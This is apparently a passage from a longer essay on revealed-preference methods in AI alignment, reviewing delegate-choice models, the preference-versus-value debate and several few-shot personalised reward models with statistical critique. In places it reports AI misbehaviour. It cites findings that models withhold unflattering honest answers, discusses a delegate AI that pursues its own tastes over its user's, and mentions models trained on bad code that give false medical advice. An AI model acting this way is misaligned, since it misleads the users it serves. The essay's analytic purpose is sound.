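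Weather records would show that the desert forecaster is wrong, but there is no comparable record for checking a ranking of replies. A model that always prefers accurate medical advice and one that always prefers dangerous advice can both rank replies without any cycles. *Revealed Rationality* cites budget tasks in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an average efficiency index above 0.997 in each of four domains, higher than people's in comparable experiments. This suggests that the model chose consistently, at least with two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, but it doesn't show that its choices were good for anyone.

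Training a model to be consistent doesn't determine which goal it will be consistent with. When three answers form a cycle, reversing any one of them reduces the inconsistency penalty to zero, but at most one of the three resulting rankings matches what the user wants. Andrews accepts this and presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

A developer can then ask what goal a consistent model is pursuing. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a language model for its probabilities and its decision, then find the penalties for different outcomes that best explain the decision. For a medical model, this might show how many unnecessary treatments it would accept to avoid one missed diagnosis, but somebody would still have to judge whether that number is right.

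### Whose preferences the choices show

Once people let assistants book hotels or buy groceries for them, much of the choice data will come from the assistants. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers a delegate that sometimes follows its user's preferences and sometimes its own. The probability that it picks option x from menu S is

α × u(x) / u(S) + (1 − α) × v(x) / v(S).

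Here u(x) is a positive number measuring how much the user likes x, v(x) is the same for the delegate, and u(S) and v(S) are the totals over the menu S. Each fraction extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger menus, with u(x) equal to e raised to the reward. *Compliance*, α, is the probability that the delegate follows the user. *Alignment* is how similar u and v are.

In one of Suleymanov's examples, which we can imagine as a choice of hotels, the user and the delegate choose as follows.

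| Menu | User's choices | Delegate's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50%, 33%, 17% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| A, B | 60%, 40% | 47%, 53% |
| A, C | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% |
| B, C | 67%, 33% | 53%, 47% |

The user likes the hotels in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. The delegate likes them in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 and follows the user half the time, so the two sets of tastes nearly cancel. Anyone who saw only the bookings would think the user hardly cared which hotel they stayed in.

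The clue is that the delegate picks A and B equally often from the menu of three, but picks B more often when C is missing. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the user's own choices satisfy. Write d for the delegate's exact share of choices from the menu of three and d′ for its share from the pair A and B, with h and h′ for the user's. Then

α = (d_A d′_B − d_B d′_A) / (d_A h′_B + h_A d′_B − d_B h′_A − h_B d′_A) = (1/45) / (2/45) = 1/2.

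The numerator measures how much the delegate's relative preference for A and B shifts between the menus. The denominator measures how much this relative preference differs between the delegate on one menu and the user on the other. Once we know α, we can subtract the user's part of each probability to recover the delegate's own tastes.

Given exact probabilities for the delegate's and the user's choices, this works whenever the two differ. If the choices are identical, the delegate may share the user's tastes, or it may have very different tastes but always obey. Suleymanov points out that these cases carry different risks. A small drop in obedience does no harm if the delegate wants what the user wants, but could do a lot of harm if it wants the opposite.

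An analyst who sees only the delegate's choices also can't tell whose tastes are whose, because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α gives exactly the same probabilities. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, and a delegate that violates independence, the analyst can almost always recover the two sets of tastes themselves. In his second example, one set makes option D five times as attractive as option A, the other does the reverse, and the delegate uses the first set three quarters of the time. The analyst can't tell whether this delegate mostly obeys a user who prefers D or mostly disobeys a user who prefers A.

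Real data would be much less clear than these examples. In the hotel example, A's share of the choices between A and B is 50 percent on the menu of three and 47 percent on the pair. Detecting this difference with 80 percent power would take about 5,300 choices from the menu of three and 3,500 from the pair, far more hotel bookings than anyone makes. The model also assumes that the user's own tastes satisfy independence. The diner who orders steak only when frog's legs are on the menu violates it, and so would a delegate that served that diner faithfully. The analyst might then wrongly conclude that the delegate had tastes of its own.

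There is some evidence that AI systems do have such tastes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that many of the preferences it found in models seem to be neither deliberately trained nor in the developers' commercial interest. For example, a model may avoid answering when an honest answer would be unflattering to the user. An assistant that learns about its user from such conversations would rarely see the user welcome criticism, because it had rarely offered any.

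### Whether preferences are values

Even choices that are entirely the user's own may be a poor guide to what the user values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual approach "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises this approach as assuming that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as basic. They want models of how people evaluate things, weigh one value against another, and act on the result with limited reasoning.

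Suppose a user prefers a medical reply that cites studies. They may care whether the advice is true, or they may need references for an essay. Both motives produce the same ranking, but they would lead to different choices if a reply cited impressive studies irrelevant to the question. This problem is much like the one with the red bus, and a developer can deal with it by asking about more varied replies.

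In other cases, asking more questions doesn't settle what someone values. Someone might read celebrity gossip instead of the news every evening, wish they didn't, and install an app that blocks gossip sites. To conclude that they value being informed, the analyst has to treat installing the app as better evidence than the evening's reading, and nothing in the choices themselves justifies that.

An assistant can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that matching a system to someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. It adds that a standard based only on satisfying preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. If an assistant shows a user only short replies until they lose patience with long ones, their later choices may be perfectly consistent, and the assistant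 will predict them well.

Smart and colleagues examined how far AI researchers rely on preferences. They started from papers that cite four influential works on alignment, kept 94 that deal substantially with human values, and had two people annotate each paper. The table gives the main results and how often the annotators agreed on each question.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
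| Doesn't say which people's values it means | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The finding about preferences partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers, since most of the four starting works are about learning from human feedback. The last row is weak evidence because the annotators disagreed about half the time. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 percent, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70 percent. The lack of definitions is harder to attribute to the choice of papers, because a paper on aligning AI with human values should define those values, whichever method it uses.

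Defenders of preference methods can reply that choices are the only evidence everybody provides. People disagree about moral principles, and many can't put their own into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Past bookings might have shown a dislike of long waits that the traveller never thought to mention. The paper's experiment compares the two sources directly by giving an AI agent either a person's past choices between risky options or instructions the person wrote.

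This reply is right that choices often contain information that instructions leave out, but it goes too far in calling them the only evidence. People also explain themselves, complain, and regret what they did. An analyst can use all of this, given some assumptions about when to believe it.

The critics have a similar difficulty, because a claim about someone's values can be as hard to contradict as an unrestricted utility function. If a developer says that a user values honesty, but counts both blunt and gentle replies as honest, no choice between them could prove the developer wrong. The claim becomes testable when the developer predicts what the user will do, for example that they will choose blunt criticism of a cover letter they are proud of.

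## Claims that values can be learned from a few choices

Most developers of personalised assistants support their claims by showing how well their systems predict a user's held-out choices. Several recent systems predict these well when given between three and fifty choices per person.

### Three pairs of replies

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report good predictions from only three pairs of replies per user. P-GenRM is a language model that reads a few pairs of replies, each marked with the user's pick, and writes a description of that user. It turns the description into weighted criteria, scores two new replies against them, and predicts that the user will pick the higher-scoring one. The researchers trained versions for one to four pairs and tested them on data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

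| Pairs per user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which treats all users alike, got 67.2 percent right. P-GenRM did worse than this with one or two pairs and 5.5 points better with three. The standard error of each figure is about two points.

Zhang and colleagues say that one pair shows only a one-off choice and two can't form a pattern, while three provide the "minimal structure needed to assess preference consistency". Three pairs are the minimum for a test of transitivity, but only if they compare the same three replies with one another. Pairs from different Chatbot Arena prompts share no replies, so no choices between them can violate transitivity. The researchers also used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated several replies to each message from 1 to 100. Pairs taken from those ratings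 can share replies but, as with UltraFeedback, the resulting preferences can't form a cycle.

Consistency could also mean that a user keeps favouring the same quality, such as brevity. Three unrelated pairs can test this if the developer names the quality in advance. If each pair has a shorter and a longer reply, a user who cares only about length must always pick the shorter or always pick the longer, and someone choosing at random would do so one time in four. But two pairs could contradict the claim that the user cares only about length, so three isn't the minimum here either.

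P-GenRM, however, selects its criteria after receiving the choices. Suppose it can select from ten qualities, each equally likely to favour either reply in a pair, independently of the others. If someone makes three choices by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one quality favours all three chosen replies or all three rejected ones is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent.

The criteria can also change with the topic. In one example, P-GenRM gave creativity and depth 10 points out of 100 when a user asked for music recommendations. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it dropped creativity and gave philosophical engagement 15 points. People may well want different things from different conversations, but if the criteria can change this way, the system can attribute any conflict between three picks to a difference in topic. The table therefore shows how prediction improves with more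 pairs, but not whether the users were consistent.

### A few weights per person

Other systems limit what can vary between people. PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, adds up weighted scores for each reply, like the assistant's model of brevity, citations and bluntness. But the developer uses many people's choices to learn the base functions that produce the scores, and fits only the weights to each person. On PRISM, using more than about six base functions helped little. For simulated users, replies chosen with the fitted weights beat the original model's replies 77 percent of the time after five answers, 83 percent after ten and 85 percent after twenty.

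Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices. They used the first 15 to fit the weights. In the other 15, one reply came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the other was a personalised version. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval: 57 to 77 percent). That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 choices were independent, which could mean that personalisation worked much better for some people than for others.

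In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of model with up to 128 learned features. They tested it on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. With 32 features and ten answers from a new user, the model predicted about 70 percent of that user's other choices, and it improved with 30 answers. Two general-purpose language models, given the same ten answers in a prompt, did no better than chance.

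*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives everyone the same questionnaire and fits 20 weights per user. GPT-4o made the choices on behalf of ten fantasy characters and eight imaginary users. After 64 choices per character, the fitted model correctly predicted 69 percent of the held-out choices, against 33 percent for guessing. After 50 choices per imaginary user, it predicted 75 percent, against 25 percent for guessing.

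*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on the choices of many simulated users, so that it can adapt to a new user whose choices appear in its prompt. The method uses no explicit weights. For simulated users, the model's replies beat those of an unpersonalised model 66 percent of the time after one choice and 83 percent after eight. In a study of 50 people, each made nine choices for the model to learn from and 11 to test it. They preferred the personalised replies 68 percent of the time against the original model, and 72 percent against one trained on the same data without personalisation.

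| System | Choices used per person | Personal part | Compared with | Held-out choices per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM | 3 | Written description and criteria | Reward model shared by all users | About 11 in PRISM |
| PReF, human study | 15 | A few weights | GPT-4o without personalisation | 15 |
| FSPO, human study | 9 | Whatever the model infers from 9 choices | Two models without personalisation | 11 |
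| Reward features | 10 to 50 | 32 weights | Reward model shared by all users | 985 |
| FaST | 50 or 64 | 20 weights | Reward model trained separately for each user | 25 or about 32 |

Except for the ratings in PRISM, each question in these studies has its own set of replies, so one person's choices can't form a cycle. FaST shares a questionnaire between users, which helps a developer compare people, but the sets of replies that one person sees still don't overlap.

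Some of the models also have more weights than answers. A model with 32 weights can generally fit any answers to 10 or 30 comparisons, and by Cover's calculation it could fit answers chosen by coin toss on 50 comparisons about 98 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues treat N choices as an N-bit description that can represent up to 2^N users. If every pattern of answers describes a possible user, no pattern can contradict the model.

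Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that a single set of weights implies too much precision when data are scarce. They note that users in PRISM have only 5.7 conversations on average. Their method turns each choice into a guess about the user's tastes, with a mean and a variance, and combines the guesses.

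This approach is more cautious, but conflicting choices don't make the combined guess less certain. Combining two guesses that each have a variance of 1 gives a variance of 0.5, whether their means are both +1 or are +1 and −1. Only the combined mean differs, at 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An estimate in the middle may spread weight over several styles, so a user with mixed tastes can look the same as one who chooses by coin toss.

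### An earlier attempt to learn any person's values

Before these systems existed, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* how an AI system could learn any individual's values quickly and without doing harm while learning. Their program chose among short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and received a numerical score for each choice. It learned from 25 actions over 1,000 steps, and the researchers then tested it on 25 others.

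The program did better on new actions when its measure of similarity between actions matched people's. But when the researchers instead based the reward on the number of characters in each description, a human-like measure did not work best.

But the scores for honesty, fairness and eight other qualities were averages over 20 raters, so the program wasn't learning any one person's values. It also received an average of 40 scores per action, far more feedback than a few choices provide. The exception among the ten was how difficult an action is, where human-like similarity brought no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person. Of the ten qualities, difficulty is therefore the closest to the problem of learning an individual's values.

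### Why held-out predictions are a real test

Developers can make a good case that it hardly matters whether the first few choices could have contradicted the model, because the later ones could. The reward-feature model could have fitted any ten answers, but that flexibility would not let it predict 70 percent of the next 985 choices made by someone tossing a coin.

Held-out choices can also show that a model fits well for the wrong reasons. On the fantasy characters' choices, Thonet and colleagues compared their 20 weights with ordinary reward models trained separately for each character. With the same underlying language model, the ordinary reward models fitted 96 percent of the training choices but predicted 64 percent of the held-out ones. The 20 weights fitted 75 percent of the training choices and predicted 69 percent of the held-out ones.

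The second part of the reply is that a few choices from one person can be enough when combined with other people's choices. Suppose a developer has learned from thousands of users that almost everyone belongs to one of two types. One type likes short summaries, cited advice and blunt criticism, and the other likes the opposite of all three. A new user's first answer shows which type they are, which predicts their next two answers. Only two of the eight possible patterns of answers fit the model, so three choices can contradict it even if no reply appears in more than one pair. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would fail this test 75 percent of the time.

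Barreto and colleagues prove a result about how to collect the choices from which a developer learns such shared structure. Suppose m people each make n choices. The uncertainty about how well a given model will predict new people's choices depends mainly on

(W/n + B) / m,

where W measures how much the model's error varies among one person's choices, and B how much its average error varies between people. Asking the same people more questions reduces only the first term, while asking more people reduces both. If W is 0.2 and B is 0.01, 10,000 choices from 100 people give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. One choice each from 10,000 people gives about 0.5.

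For a fixed total number of choices, the bound therefore implies that it is best to collect one choice each from as many people as possible. But a single choice cannot show that someone is inconsistent, so this way of learning what people have in common provides no test of the values inferred for any one person.

### What the predictions test

A correct prediction from a few choices supports two claims together, that the structure learned from other people is right and that this person fits it on similar questions. Suppose a user in the two-type example picks the short summary, the advice without citations and the blunt criticism. Then either people don't come in two types, or this user is an exception. The developer can tell which only by checking how well other new users fit the two types.

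Researchers build structure into simulated users' preferences, so it isn't surprising that a few answers reveal a few traits. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, each user's preferences are a sum of 13 features, although the model has to discover useful features for itself. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each of their 84 simulated users two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as preferring concise or verbose replies.

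Singh and colleagues went further to make their simulated users consistent. When a user's description didn't settle a choice, they had a language model pick at random and add a detail to the description that would justify the same pick in future. They report that this reduced the entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13. Two answers to the same question would then agree about 94 percent of the time, up from 55 percent. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave the same answer only 68 percent of the time after three days. The 50 real participants provide better evidence for FSPO than the simulated users, because nobody had edited their preferences to make them consistent.

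The participants in Singh and colleagues' study answered questions like the ones people ask when they want a recommendation. The researchers left out value-based questions because reinforcing someone's travel preferences does less harm than reinforcing their political ones. The study therefore shows that nine choices can help a model give suggestions people like, but not that those choices reveal people's values.

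Tested as a reward model on PRISM, which includes controversial questions, FSPO predicted 82.8 percent of held-out choices, against 61.7 percent for a model shared by everyone. P-GenRM scored 65.3 percent on a version of PRISM filtered to contain difficult cases, so its score can't be compared with FSPO's.

Similar questions also bring similar replies. Barreto and colleagues tested a modest change in the replies by having their model choose among up to 40 written by language models other than those used to produce its training data. The simulated users preferred its picks to the shared model's, and did so more often as the number of candidates grew. This is encouraging, but the users still judged every reply by the same 13 features. And since several reward functions can lead to the same choices, even perfect predictions wouldn't show why a real user made those choices.

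### How many held-out choices one person needs

An average over many people can show that a method works, but a claim about one person's values needs enough choices from that person. Suppose a shared model predicts 60 percent of people's choices, and the developer wants to know whether a personal model does better for one user. If its true accuracy is p₁ and the figure to beat is p₀, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power needs about

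n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

held-out choices. For p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.7, this is 142. If the developer instead tests both models on the user's own choices, and they make different predictions on 30 percent of them, the number is about 180.

With 15 held-out choices, as in the PReF study, the personal model would have to get at least 13 right to pass such a test. A model with a true accuracy of 70 percent would pass only 13 percent of the time. With the 11 choices in the FSPO study, it would pass 11 percent of the time.

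Both studies measured how often people preferred the personalised reply, which would be 50 percent by chance. This is easier to test, but 15 choices are still too few for one person. Someone who really prefers personalised replies 67 percent of the time would show a significant preference in only 22 percent of such sessions, and it would take about 52 choices to reach 80 percent power. The 420 choices from all the volunteers together are good evidence that PReF helps on average, but they don't show which volunteers' preferences it inferred correctly.

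An assistant may need only ten answers to fit a user's weights, but it may need more than a hundred to show that the weights are right for this user and not just for people in general.

### Using someone else's choices

An easier check is to run the same system with another user's answers. If it predicts 70 percent of people's choices from their own answers and 69 percent from a stranger's, almost all of its success comes from what people have in common. If accuracy falls to 58 percent with a stranger's answers, the user's own answers clearly matter.

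Zhang and colleagues tested a version of P-GenRM that scored replies using the preferences of eight similar users, leaving out the scores it would have based on the user's own preferences. The table compares this version with the standard one and with the reward model shared by all users.

| Source of the prediction | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own choices | 72.7% | 65.3% |
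| Eight similar users | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Reward model shared by all users | 67.2% | 63.3% |

The user's own choices improved accuracy by about six points on Chatbot Arena and eight on PRISM. This is the study's best evidence that P-GenRM learns something about individual users, and more informative than the jump from two pairs to three. But the comparison doesn't fully replace the user's choices with other people's, because the system needs the user's own choices to decide which other users are similar. Using the choices of a randomly picked stranger would make a cleaner comparison.

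Even then, part of the difference might come from the user's earlier prompts. These may show that the user is a programmer or a student, which could help a model predict their later choices regardless of which replies they preferred before. To check, a developer could keep the prompts and replies but randomly change which reply in each pair is marked as preferred, much as permutation tests shuffle purchases. If accuracy stayed the same, the system would be learning from what the user asked about and not from what they chose.

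### Whether values must have few dimensions

PReF and similar systems assume that a few numbers can capture how people differ. A more general argument is that nobody could learn human values from behaviour unless those values had few dimensions. It relies on a bound that Abbeel and Ng proved in 2004 for apprenticeship learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the learner watches someone act and tries to do equally well. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, it is enough to observe

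m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

demonstrations, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, δ the probability of missing that target, and γ the discount factor. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 21 billion for 1,000 features and 120 million for ten. The argument takes a figure of 20 billion to mean that learning complex values would be hopeless, and concludes that we should hope for simple ones.

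But the bound shows only that a certain number of demonstrations is enough, not that fewer would fail. Most of its size also comes from factors other than the number of features. The factor 1/(ε(1 − γ))² alone is a million, and changing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the bound a hundred times smaller.

Even the dependence on k is mostly avoidable. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. The learner therefore only has to estimate each feature's average to within ε/2, which takes

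2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

demonstrations. This is about 21 million for 1,000 features and 12 million for ten, so having a hundred times fewer features saves less than half of the demonstrations.

Apprenticeship learning also doesn't require the learner to find out what the demonstrator values. A learner whose behaviour produces the same average features as the demonstrator's earns the same reward, whatever weights the demonstrator gives those features.

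The argument is right that simpler preferences are easier to learn, and this is clearer with comparisons than with demonstrations. For a linear reward function, with an allowed error of 10 percent and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, the PAC learning formula gives about 130 comparisons for ten features and 10,000 for 1,000 features, up to a constant factor. Ten thousand comparisons is far too many for one user, though far fewer than 20 billion.

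The argument also implies that accuracy should level off after a number of comparisons between the order of k log k and k², where k is the number of dimensions. For k = 10, these expressions give 23 and 100, but the unknown constants could change either one a lot, so the estimate of around 150 comparisons is only a guess. A developer could still test the prediction by plotting accuracy on held-out choices against the number of comparisons.

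P-GenRM stops improving after three pairs, and PReF gains only two points between ten answers and twenty. This early levelling-off doesn't prove that values are simple, because accuracy can also level off when people answer inconsistently, when the questions cover only a few of the things they care about, or when the researchers gave their simulated users only a few traits.

Supporters of the argument also point to experiments in which training a language model to write bad code makes it behave badly in unrelated ways, such as giving false medical advice. One or a few directions in the model's internal activity seem to control this change, which suggests that the model represents goodness in few dimensions. The objection is that a few directions can still stand for something that takes a very long description. A model may also have a single direction for elephants, but we couldn't explain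 elephants to an alien by sending one number, because the number is useful only to something that already knows what elephants are.

One answer to this objection is that the description has a limited size, because a model with 8 billion parameters fits in about 8 gigabytes and its representation of goodness takes up only part of that. But that limit is about 64 billion bits, and ten comparisons supply at most ten bits.

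PReF likewise combines a short personal part with a long shared one. A user's weights may be only six numbers, but the base functions they multiply come from a neural network with half a billion parameters, trained on other users' choices. If a parent wants medical replies that won't frighten a sick child, and no base function responds to that, further answers will adjust the six weights but never reveal this preference.
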